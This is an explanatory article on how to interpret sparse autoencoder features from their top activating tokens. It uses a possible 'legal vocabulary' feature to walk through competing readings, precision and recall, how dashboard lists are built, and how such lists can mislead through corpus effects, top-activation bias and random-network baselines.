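# Interpreting a sparse autoencoder feature from its top activating tokens: does it track legal vocabulary?

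## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what could "tracks legal vocabulary" mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a few active parts at a time. Each of those parts is called a feature. An SAE usually has thousands of features, and nobody specifies beforehand what each should stand for, so a person or another language model has to work out what it means. The common method is to run a large body of text through the language model, sort the text by how strongly the feature activates, and read the top examples. If those are words like "plaintiff", "statute" and "appeal", a reader would naturally conclude that the feature tracks legal vocabulary.

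Whether that conclusion is right can matter in practice. Zhang and Ashley (2026) point out in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* that a model may connect a passage with reverse engineering because it detects the legally relevant fact, familiar wording, or the commercial setting. Someone auditing a legal application would want to know which of these explains the connection.

### Tokens, layers and activity vectors

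A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates them. A token's first vector depends only on the token itself. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how the later vectors come to represent the word as it is used in a particular text. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do further computation on the result.

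A model that predicts the next token processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The word "court" starts with the same vector in "the players walked onto the court" and "the defendant appeared in court", but the layers can make the two vectors different because "players" and "defendant" come earlier. When a text opens with "Court", there are no earlier words to indicate which meaning is intended.

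*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models, including Pythia-70M, whose vectors each hold 512 numbers. An SAE takes its vectors from one place in one model, so a feature's index identifies it only when the model, layer and SAE are also known.

### Why researchers do not just read the neurons

Studying single neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, would be simplest, but many of them look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

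The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, but few of them occur at any one token, so it can represent each with its own combination of neurons and tolerate some interference. Bricken and colleagues add a second reason. Take one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that fires in both.

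Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this picture in late 2026, arguing that the field had misread its standard evidence for polysemantic neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B found that nearly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) had one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. It found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That is compatible with the older observations, because a neuron can fire on many things and still add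 one concept at a time. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone needs SAEs. It does not make an SAE feature easier to interpret, and the same disagreement over what counts as one meaning applies to SAE features.

### How an SAE rebuilds the vector

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has two halves. The encoder turns the activity vector x into one activation for each feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

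Here b_d is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts first. The matrix W_e has one row per feature, and multiplying a row by the shifted vector gives a single number, which is large when the vector matches that row's pattern. The offset b_e then shifts each feature's number up or down, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

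Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, a vector of length 1 that the decoder adds in proportion to the activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of all the activations, so every feature that fires adds to the loss.

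An invented case with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activity vector at the token "plaintiff" is (2.0, 1.0, 1.5) and b_d is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtraction leaves (1.5, 0.5, 1.0). Let the feature's row of W_e be (0.8, −0.4, 0.6) and its entry in b_e be −0.5. Then:

(1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) + (1.0 × 0.6) − 0.5 = 1.1

The result is positive, so the activation is 1.1. For the token "banana", with the vector (0.5, 1.5, 1.0), the same sum is −0.6, so ReLU sets it to zero and the feature is off. For "plaintiff", if the feature's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the decoder adds 1.1 times that direction to b_d and gets (1.16, 0.50, 1.38). The squared error against the true vector is about 0.97. A second feature could reduce this error, but its activation would add to the penalty.

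Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs, described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), keep only the K largest activations at each token. JumpReLU SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

With any of these methods, most features are off at most tokens. A feature's density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues trained their main SAE on 8 billion vectors of 512 numbers each and gave it 4,096 features. Of these, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. One of the working features, which responds mostly to abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, has a density of 0.02%, so it would fire about 200 times in a million tokens of text.

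Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many strips will recur and can be used to rebuild several words, but no strip is a piece of what any word means. SAE features often look interpretable, which suggests that they are more meaningful than the strips, but the evidence that a feature has a particular meaning has to come from outside the training.

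### Six readings of "tracks legal vocabulary"

Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a phrase in ordinary language can describe. The phrase "tracks legal vocabulary" proposes a concept for a feature, but it is imprecise, and published labels are no more precise. Cunningham and colleagues list a feature that GPT-4 described as "legal terms and court case references". Grindrod drew 25 features at random from SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B and found one labeled "statements and references in legal or formal contexts" and another labeled "legal case information and citations". The first of these three labels is partly about words, the second is about settings, and the third is about a particular kind of content. Such a label could mean at least six different things.

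1. One word. The feature fires on "legal" wherever it stands and is zero on "statute" and "court". SAEs with few features yield many one-word features. Bricken and colleagues also got them from a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled, so a feature of this kind is weak evidence about anything the model has learned.

2. A set of legal terms wherever they occur. "Statute", "tort", "plaintiff" and "court" all make the feature fire, in a judgment or in a novel, and the ordinary words around them do not. Since the claim is about the words themselves, a tennis court counts too.

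3. The legal sense of ambiguous words. "Sentence" should make the feature fire after "the judge handed down a" and leave it at zero after "underline the verb in each". There is no prediction for "plaintiff", which has only a legal sense. Bricken and colleagues think it makes sense for a model to separate senses in this way, and borrow the example of "die", which is an article in German and has to do with death or dice in English.

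4. Legal subject matter or documents, whatever the word. Nearly every token of a contract should make the feature fire, down to "the" and the dates, while a legal term in a shopping list should not. Bricken and colleagues call these context features and found them for DNA sequences and for base64, a way of writing data as text.

5. Something narrower. A feature for appeals procedure would fire on "appellant" and "affirmed" and be zero on "tenant" and "felony". Real cases can be narrower still: Bricken and colleagues found a series of features that fire one after another along a stock warranty disclaimer in software licences. Larger SAEs have more narrow features because of feature splitting, the replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones.

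6. A situation in which a legal word is likely to come next. The feature fires on "the" after "the judge denied", where "motion" or "appeal" would fit, and is zero on "motion" itself if an ordinary word should follow. Bricken and colleagues describe a mathematical counterpart. It fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator", and also fires on adjectives like "special" that come before such nouns. Testing this reading requires the feature's output weights, the estimated amounts by which it raises or lowers each possible next token.

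The invented tokens below show where the readings differ. "Yes" means the feature should fire, and a dash means the reading makes no prediction.

| Token and context | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) | (5) appeals | (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal" in "she took notes on a yellow legal pad" | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| "court" in "the players walked onto the court" | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
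| "court" in "the defendant appeared in court" | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "plaintiff" in a school spelling list | no | yes | – | no | no | no |
| "Tuesday" in "the judge adjourned the trial until Tuesday" | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| "remanded" in "the appellate court reversed and remanded" | no | yes | – | yes | yes | no |
| The second "the" in "the judge granted the" | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

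Ordinary legal prose rarely separates the readings this well, because legal facts, terms and documents appear together. Zhang and Ashley's study of 26 fact patterns from American trade-secret disputes, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures", had this problem. They wrote thousands of short passages with the help of language models and measured how well a single SAE feature could rank passages that contain a pattern above passages that lack it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer for each pattern, single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in three models, while sets of five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. A classifier that used only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect on the same passages. The scores therefore make it clear that the features carry information about the legal patterns, but not whether the features respond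 to the facts or to the phrases that usually express them.

### Precision and recall

We can test a proposed meaning for a feature by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokens the feature fires on that fit the meaning. Recall is the share of the tokens fitting the meaning that the feature fires on. Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity, respectively. The same feature can have different precision and recall for different proposed meanings. A hypothetical feature that fires on 100 tokens in a corpus of 100,000 has a density of 0.1%.

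| Proposed meaning | Tokens in the corpus that fit | Firings that fit, out of 100 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) The word "legal" | 50 | 4 | 4% | 8% |
| (2) Legal terms anywhere | 400 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| (4) Any token in a legal document | 5,000 | 95 | 95% | 1.9% |
| (5) Terms of appeals procedure | 75 | 72 | 72% | 96% |

Reading 4 has the highest precision, but the feature is inactive on 98% of the tokens that reading covers. Precision can never fall when a proposed meaning is widened to include more tokens, so a vague label always scores well on it. "Legal terms" has 80% precision, but the feature doesn't activate on four out of five legal terms. The appeals reading has eight points less precision but 76 points more recall, which makes it the best description of the four.

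Figures of this kind exist where a program can decide which tokens fit. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, whose characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, roughly 620 times its share of the text. They chose that feature partly because it was easy to check, and they note that most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, allow no such simple test. Legal vocabulary doesn't either, because somebody has to decide whether "party", "notice" and "consideration" count as legal terms before either figure can be calculated, and the answer depends on which of the six readings is being tested.

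## How are the top activating tokens collected and read?

To choose between the six readings, a researcher first has to see what makes the feature fire, usually by reading a list of its top examples. Some of the choices the researcher makes in compiling that list change what it contains.

Neuroscientists and vision researchers used this method before anyone tried it on language models. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a neuroscience paper that reported a hippocampal cell that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Goh and colleagues later reported a similar neuron for Spider-Man in CLIP, a model that links images with text, which they identified partly by collecting the examples that made it fire. OpenAI also published visualizations of the neurons in eight vision models on a public website called Microscope.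 For language models, Bills and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked it for a short explanation. Bricken and colleagues then published a page of examples for every feature in their SAEs, and Callum McDougall's software library *SAE-VIS* let other researchers make pages with the same layout. Decode Research extended that library in *SAEDashboard* (2024). Many people now read these pages, called dashboards, on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts them for several models.

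### Building the list

The corpus limits what a list can contain. A feature that fires only on patent claims will have an empty list if the corpus has no patents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, and recorded activations from SAEs with about 131,000 features each. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the training data, only 1% never fired.

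Researchers usually cut the corpus into prompts of equal length, so the next choice is how long to make them. Paulo and colleagues used 256 tokens. The share of features that never fired fell from 15% at that length to 5% at 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. This is probably because the model can only use earlier tokens from the same prompt. In a prompt of 128 tokens, the average token has about 64 others before it. If a contract is cut into prompts this short, only the first contains the title, so a feature that depends on the title could stay off for the rest of the contract.

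Many models also expect a special marker at the start of a text. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, left out activations at the start and end markers when they trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on Gemma's start marker after learning that the SAEs had not been trained on it. An SAE can produce a large but meaningless activation on a kind of token it wasn't trained on, so leaving the marker in could put it at the top of the list.

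One run over the corpus is enough for all the features, because the encoder computes every feature's activation on a token from the same vector. An SAE with 24,576 features and a corpus of 3.1 million tokens produces about 77 billion activations, nearly all of them zero. The software doesn't need to hold them all at once. The example that comes with *SAEDashboard* processes 256 features in batches of 64.

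If the software ranks individual tokens, one passage can take up several lines of the list. On Neuronpedia's page for a feature labeled "references to courtrooms", a passage containing "both in the courtroom and outside the courtroom" appears twice, once for each "courtroom", with an activation of 38.59 both times. Ranking each passage by its strongest token would avoid this. Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem by taking only ten tokens from each passage for their collection of 100 million, which also limits how much of a list a single long document can fill.

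Copies of the same text are harder to remove, since news stories and legal boilerplate appear on many websites. Neuronpedia's page for a feature labeled "legal terms and rulings" has two lines about a jury that "unanimously found" a former governor of Connecticut guilty. Their activations are 15.28 and 14.23, and different text comes before the sentence in each. A program that removes only exact copies of whole passages would keep both, but comparing only the firing token and three tokens on either side would identify the duplicate.

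Finally, the software prints each token with some of the surrounding text. Bricken and colleagues showed four tokens on each side. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token passages, with the firing tokens at any position, and expected to do badly on features that stay active over longer stretches. Dashboards normally highlight tokens according to how strongly the feature fires. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, underlines each token in colour and shows the strongest passages by default.

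Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes dashboards that show a feature's top activating tokens alongside basic statistics, correlated neurons and the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. Readers can also download the data or type in their own text to see where the feature fires.

### How much of the feature is in the list?

The top 20 examples are a very small share of most features' activations. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for a feature labeled "legal terms and court-related actions" in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The page's settings are 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The feature's density is 0.454%, so it fires on about 14,300 of those tokens, and the top 20 are 0.14% of its firings.

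Settings vary between Neuronpedia pages. The page for another GPT-2 Small feature, labeled "legal and security-related terms and concepts", uses the same number of prompts. The page for a feature of the newer Gemma 3 12B, labeled "legal actions and claims", uses 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens from the Pile. The table applies the same calculation to all three features and to the PLOS ONE feature of Bricken and colleagues.

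| Feature | Tokens searched | Density | Approximate firings | Share in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal terms and court-related actions" | 3.1 million | 0.454% | 14,300 | 0.14% |
| "Legal and security-related terms and concepts" | 3.1 million | 0.499% | 15,700 | 0.13% |
| "Legal actions and claims" | 100.6 million | 0.083% | 83,500 | 0.02% |
| PLOS ONE in citations | 100 million | 0.02% | 20,000 | 0.10% |

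A larger corpus gives the feature more chances to fire strongly, so a list of the same length comes from an even thinner slice at the top. It does help with rare features, which might otherwise have only a handful of firings to show. The courtroom feature has a density of 0.012%, which would mean about 380 firings in 3.1 million tokens, so 20 examples would be about 5% of them. Those 20 would still be the strongest cases, and *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that it lets users test features on new text because such examples can be misleading.

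### Reading the tokens and their surroundings

The highlighted tokens are best read first on their own, with the surrounding text covered. For example, a feature on Neuronpedia has a label that begins "specific entities, such as company names and legal terms". Its strongest tokens include "Exxon", "intellectual", "teacher", "project", "flying" and "animal", none of which is a legal term. The passages around them are full of legal language, such as "felony conviction" and "lawsuit", so someone who skims whole passages could easily conclude that the feature fires on legal vocabulary. Most of the tokens seem instead to name a person, company or thing involved in a legal dispute.

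The 25 strongest activating tokens for the courtroom feature are all "courtroom". Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as "single token" if the strongest token was the same in all 20 examples from its top activation range, and this feature looks like a clear case. Further down the list are pieces of words. The feature fires at 23.21 on "thouse" in "Courthouse" and at 9.43 on the same piece in "arthouse", a type of film, so part of the response may come from spelling.

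The next step is to read the text before each token, since this is the only context that could have affected the activation. For the "legal terms and rulings" feature, the 20 strongest tokens are "ruled" (12 times), "upheld" and "found" (three times each), and "ordered" and "affirmed" (once each). These words are not especially legal in themselves, since an umpire can rule and a hiker can find something. But in every one of these passages, the subject of the verb is a court, a judge, a jury or, in one case, a court ruling. "Verbs that report what a court decided" therefore describes the list better than "legal terms" does. This is a narrow reading of the fifth kind. Unlike the published label, it implies that the feature should be weak or off on "plaintiff" and "statute".

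The text after the token is still useful in two ways. First, it shows what the token is part of. In the list with "Exxon", "intellectual" begins "intellectual property", and "ride" begins "ride-share giant Uber". Second, it allows a first check of the sixth reading, that the feature fires where a legal word is likely to come next. After the 12 cases of "ruled", the next token is "that" six times, "today" twice, and "Monday", "against", "this" and a comma once each. None of these is a legal term, which counts against the simplest version of the sixth reading, although a feature might also affect words further along.

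The reader should also check where the passages come from and discount repeats. The "legal terms and rulings" list includes two copies of a sentence about a Florida appeals court and two of the Connecticut verdict. Two lines on the courtroom page come from one report about a man who surrendered in San Antonio. Most of the passages about rulings read like news stories, so the list is good evidence of how the feature behaves in journalism but much weaker evidence of how it behaves in statutes or contracts.

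The last things to look for are near-misses, which are tokens in the same passages that fit a proposed meaning but don't activate the feature. They are often more informative than the tokens that do. If the feature fires on "ruled" but not on "court" in "the court ruled", it does not respond to legal terms in general. A list that gives only one token and one activation per passage doesn't show near-misses, but a display that colours every token does, as does typing the sentence into a live test.

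### Writing down rival readings

Several readings can usually fit the same list, and people disagree about them. On a Neuronpedia page where users uploaded their own explanations of a neuron, one wrote "court case filings". Another thought it responded to punctuation after abbreviations like "Co." and "No.", and to verbs related to lawsuits. The names of court cases often contain such abbreviations, so both explanations could come from the same passages. Labels written by language models also vary. Neuronpedia lists three for one GPT-2 Small feature, including "legal terms and mentions of court cases" and "the word 'case' in a legal context".

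For this reason, it helps to write down at least two possible labels before choosing one, along with a token that would distinguish them. "Statute" would work for the two labels just mentioned, because the feature should fire on it if the first label is right but not if the second is.

### An invented list of ten passages

The following list is invented. The firing token is in bold, and the feature is at zero on every other token.

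| Activation | Passage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | The plaintiff's attorney wrote a **motion** on Tuesday | News site |
| 9.7 | Update: the plaintiff's attorney wrote a **motion** on Tuesday | Another news site, same story |
| 9.6 | The builder's attorney withdrew the **complaint** on Friday | Local newspaper |
| 9.5 | Her lawyer sent off the **appeal** within a week | Magazine profile |
| 9.3 | The defendant received the **complaint** in March | Law firm's blog |
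| 9.3 | The defendant read the **motion** in April | Same blog post |
| 9.1 | The attorney kept her remarks brief and handed over the **brief** | Novel |
| 9.0 | Prosecutors said the **appeal** came too late | National newspaper |
| 8.8 | Litigants must staple a fee slip to the **motion** | Guide for court users |
| 8.7 | The plaintiff's **brief** ran to ninety pages | Legal news site |

The top two lines are copies of one story, and two others come from one blog post, so there are nine separate passages from eight sources. The firing tokens are "motion", "complaint", "appeal" and "brief". From these tokens alone, a reader would probably label the feature "legal terms".

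The rest of the list rules out four of the six readings:

- One word (reading 1) fails because the feature fires on four different words.
- Legal terms wherever they occur (reading 2) fails because the feature is off on "plaintiff", "attorney", "lawyer", "defendant", "prosecutors" and "litigants". Some other feature may have taken those words over, but this one still doesn't track legal terms in general.
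- Legal subject matter, whatever the word (reading 4), fails because "Tuesday", "pages" and "the" are at zero in the middle of legal passages.
- A legal word coming next (reading 6) fails because the feature is off on "a" in "the plaintiff's attorney wrote a", where a legal word would be a good guess, and then fires on "motion" itself when the next word is only "on".

Two readings remain. One is reading 3, the legal sense of ambiguous words. All four firing words also have everyday senses, and the zeros on "plaintiff" are consistent with a reading that covers only ambiguous words. The line from the novel supports this reading, since the feature fires on "brief" meaning a legal document and not on "brief" meaning short. But that is a single passage, and the legal "brief" is a noun while the other is an adjective, so the difference could be grammatical. With a window of four tokens on each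 side, the reader would see only "and handed over the brief" and would miss the comparison.

Under reading 5, the feature responds to something narrower, such as documents that people submit to a court. This also fits every line. The feature is off on "slip" in "fee slip", which is one piece of evidence against a broader version in which it responds to any document.

Deciding between reading 3 and the court-documents reading requires a different kind of passage from these ten, such as "the judge handed down a sentence". Here "sentence" is an ambiguous word used in its legal sense, but it is not a document that anyone submits. If the feature fires on it, the court-documents reading is too narrow. If the feature doesn't fire, reading 3 is too broad, and the next word to try is "affidavit", a sworn written statement. The feature should fire on "affidavit" if the court-documents reading is right.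 Reading 3 leaves this open because the word has no everyday sense.

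## How can a list of top examples mislead?

Close reading ruled out four of the six interpretations of the ten invented passages. It couldn't show whether another corpus would have produced a similar list, or whether the feature behaves the same way when it fires less strongly. These gaps matter because researchers rely heavily on such lists. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) notes that existing analyses describe SAE features almost entirely by their top tokens or their decoder weights.

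### The pattern may come from the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a single neuron can seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. BERT is an older language model that can turn a sentence into one vector, in this case of 768 numbers. The team treated each number as a neuron, sorted sentences by its value and read the top ten, much as one would for an SAE feature. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets, one of which was a random sample of 203,736 from Wikipedia. They describe what happened to neuron 221 in the other three:

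| Dataset | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for a question-answering task | 58,645 | They report an event and open with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have had no reason to doubt it.

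To find out how common this is, the team mixed three kinds of list: the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and ten random sentences. Two people read each list and noted any property that at least three sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| Kind of list | Number | Both readers found a pattern | Only one reader did | Average sentences that fit, out of ten |
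|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random sets of sentences had far fewer patterns than the top lists, so the patterns in the top lists were real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the datasets, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top list is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

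Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Within one region, the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, but they differ from the sentences farthest along that direction in another region. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations did not overlap, so even the strongest example from one dataset would not have made the other's top ten.

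Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words, but most relationships found in one dataset didn't hold in all four. The team divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce it for about 1.7% of pairs in one dataset and almost none in all four.

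Some of the patterns that readers reported were legal. They wrote "Legalese" and "Law / contracts" for lists from the Wikipedia sample, and "Law and legislative bodies" for one from the question-answering passages. They reported no legal pattern in the Quora questions or the novels. A researcher who had used only Wikipedia could have reported a legal neuron without learning how it responded to the other texts.

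The problem may be less severe for SAE features, which the team didn't study. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so any corpus will produce a full top-ten list. An SAE feature that fires only on legal text would have an empty list in a corpus with no legal text, which is a useful warning. But the mix of documents in the corpus can still make a feature look more specific to legal text than it is.

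Imagine a feature that fires on words announcing a formal decision, whether from a court, a university or an insurance company. Per token, it fires five times as often in court opinions as in other text, with equally strong activations in both. The table shows how many of its top 20 tokens should come from court opinions in four invented corpora.

| Court opinions as a share of the corpus | Expected among the top 20 | Expected among 20 random tokens |
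|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 19.6 | 18.0 |

The feature is the same in every row. In the first corpus, a reader would see 19 tokens from outside court opinions and would be unlikely to mention law. In the last, there is a 64% chance that all 20 tokens come from court opinions, and the reader would probably label the feature "legal rulings".

The last column is a good check on this. Twenty legal passages at the top of the list mean little if 18 of 20 random passages would also be legal. Testing the feature on a second corpus is a better check, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several. A surprising list can also reveal something about the corpus. Bricken and colleagues concluded from the frequency of their PLOS ONE feature that the Pile is heavily skewed towards scientific text.

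### The strongest firings are not a fair sample

Suppose a researcher picks 20 of a feature's firings at random and finds that all 20 are on legal text. If the true share of legal firings is p, the probability of this result is p²⁰. That probability is 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

and is lower for any smaller p. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the feature's firings are legal. If one of the 20 had not been legal, the figure would be 78%.

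This reasoning works because every firing was equally likely to be sampled. A top-20 list includes only the 20 strongest firings, so the 86% bound doesn't apply to the weaker ones, which are nearly all of the feature's firings.

Suppose a feature fires 14,300 times, about as often as the GPT-2 Small feature labeled "legal terms and court-related actions". The strongest 1% of its firings, 143 in all, are on legal text, but only half of the others are. Its top 20 examples, and even its top 100, would all be legal text, although just over 50% of all its firings are. A random sample of 20 firings would be all legal text only about once in a million attempts, so sampling weaker firings would reveal the problem. Bricken and colleagues give the same warning about neurons, many of which seem to have a single meaning until someone looks beyond their top examples.

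Even for a random sample, the calculation assumes that the passages are independent. Imagine that 20 passages come from four documents, five from each. If one passage from a court opinion is legal, the other four almost certainly are too, so they add little information. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of observations:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of passages, m is the number from each document, and ρ is the correlation between passages from the same document. If ρ is 1, the 20 passages count as only four independent observations, and the lower bound falls from 86% to 47%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 6.7 observations and the bound is 64%. Court opinions are legal text from beginning to end, so ρ is probably closer to 1.

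Strong activations can also favour text that is simply unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each Quora question was from all the others, and found that the most distant 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, appeared in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Removing the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion, so outliers explain only part of it. SAE features may not behave the same way, but it is easy to check whether the passages at the top of a legal-looking list also appear at the top of many other features' lists. If they do, they may be there because of odd formatting or wording unrelated to law.

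### Different readings can predict the same list

Suppose a feature's top 20 tokens are all words like "plaintiff" and "statute" in published judgments. Three kinds of feature could produce this list. The most obvious is a feature for legal terms. A feature for court opinions could also produce it, by firing weakly on every word of a judgment and most strongly on the most distinctive ones. A feature for formal prose could do the same if judgments are the most formal text in the corpus.

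Bayes' rule shows why the list doesn't help to choose between them. For any two readings A and B,

P(A | list) / P(B | list) = [P(list | A) / P(list | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the list is equally likely under both readings, the first ratio on the right is 1. A reader who thought "legal terms" three times as likely as "formal prose" before seeing the list should still think so afterwards, and another 200 lines of the same kind wouldn't change that.

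A line is stronger evidence when the two readings disagree on it. For example, the feature might fire on "plaintiff" in a casual text message, a result with a probability of 0.8 under "legal terms" but only 0.1 under "formal prose". The result is 8 times as likely under "legal terms", so odds of 3 to 1 in favor of that reading become 24 to 1. Such lines may never appear in a list of top examples, so researchers write contrast sentences.

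A feature whose top examples look legal can be responding to spelling rather than meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show five examples for a feature in the language model Pythia-6.9B that fires on the letters "Kre". One is about the censure of a Judge Kreep, another cites the case Louros v. Kreikas, and a third mentions an attorney named Kreiger. A reader who saw only these three might suggest "names in legal cases", but the other two are about a company called Kreber and a book with "Kregen" in its title.

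Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and should make claims that could turn out to be false. They improve, in stages, a vague claim about "feature-selective" neurons, which respond to one particular thing. The right-hand column below shows the same stages for an invented legal-looking feature.

| Strength | The claim in Leavitt and Morcos | A claim about a legal-looking feature |
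|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. | The feature is central to how the model handles law. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. | If the feature tracks legal vocabulary, legal terms should be among its top examples. |
| Average | If networks need selective neurons for accuracy, removing them should reduce it. | If the feature tracks legal vocabulary, it should fire on at least half of the terms in a list that the researcher wrote beforehand. |
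| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks depend more on combinations of neurons, removing those should hurt more. | It should fire on at least half of those terms in novels as well as in judgments. If it tracks formal prose instead, it should be off in casual dialogue and fire in formal writing about other subjects. |

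A top list can test only the weak claim. A feature could fail that test, but features for court opinions, formal prose and even "Kre" might all pass. The test also has no baseline for how many legal terms would appear by chance.

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that looking at examples can become a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believed. Someone who expects a legal feature can honestly decide, after seeing the list, that "notice" and "party" count as legal terms and that a line about a football match is noise. Writing down what counts as a legal term before opening the list removes most of this freedom.

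The patterns found in a top list depend on who reads it. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the average number of patterns found per list ranged from under 0.6 to 1.6 across six readers. Two readers checked each of the 29 sets of random sentences. Both found a pattern in four sets, and only one did in another 11, so a single reader found a pattern in a random set about a third of the time. A researcher can measure how often they find patterns in random text by mixing sets of random passages from the same corpus with the real top lists and labeling them all without knowing which is which.

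### An untrained network can produce similar lists

Even a list that is representative and correctly read may not show that the model has learned anything about law. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Its title comes from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

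Saliency maps in computer vision are an earlier example of this problem. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which many of these maps barely changed when the researchers replaced all of the network's weights with random ones. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, produced similar pictures. The maps looked right to people because people also find edges important.

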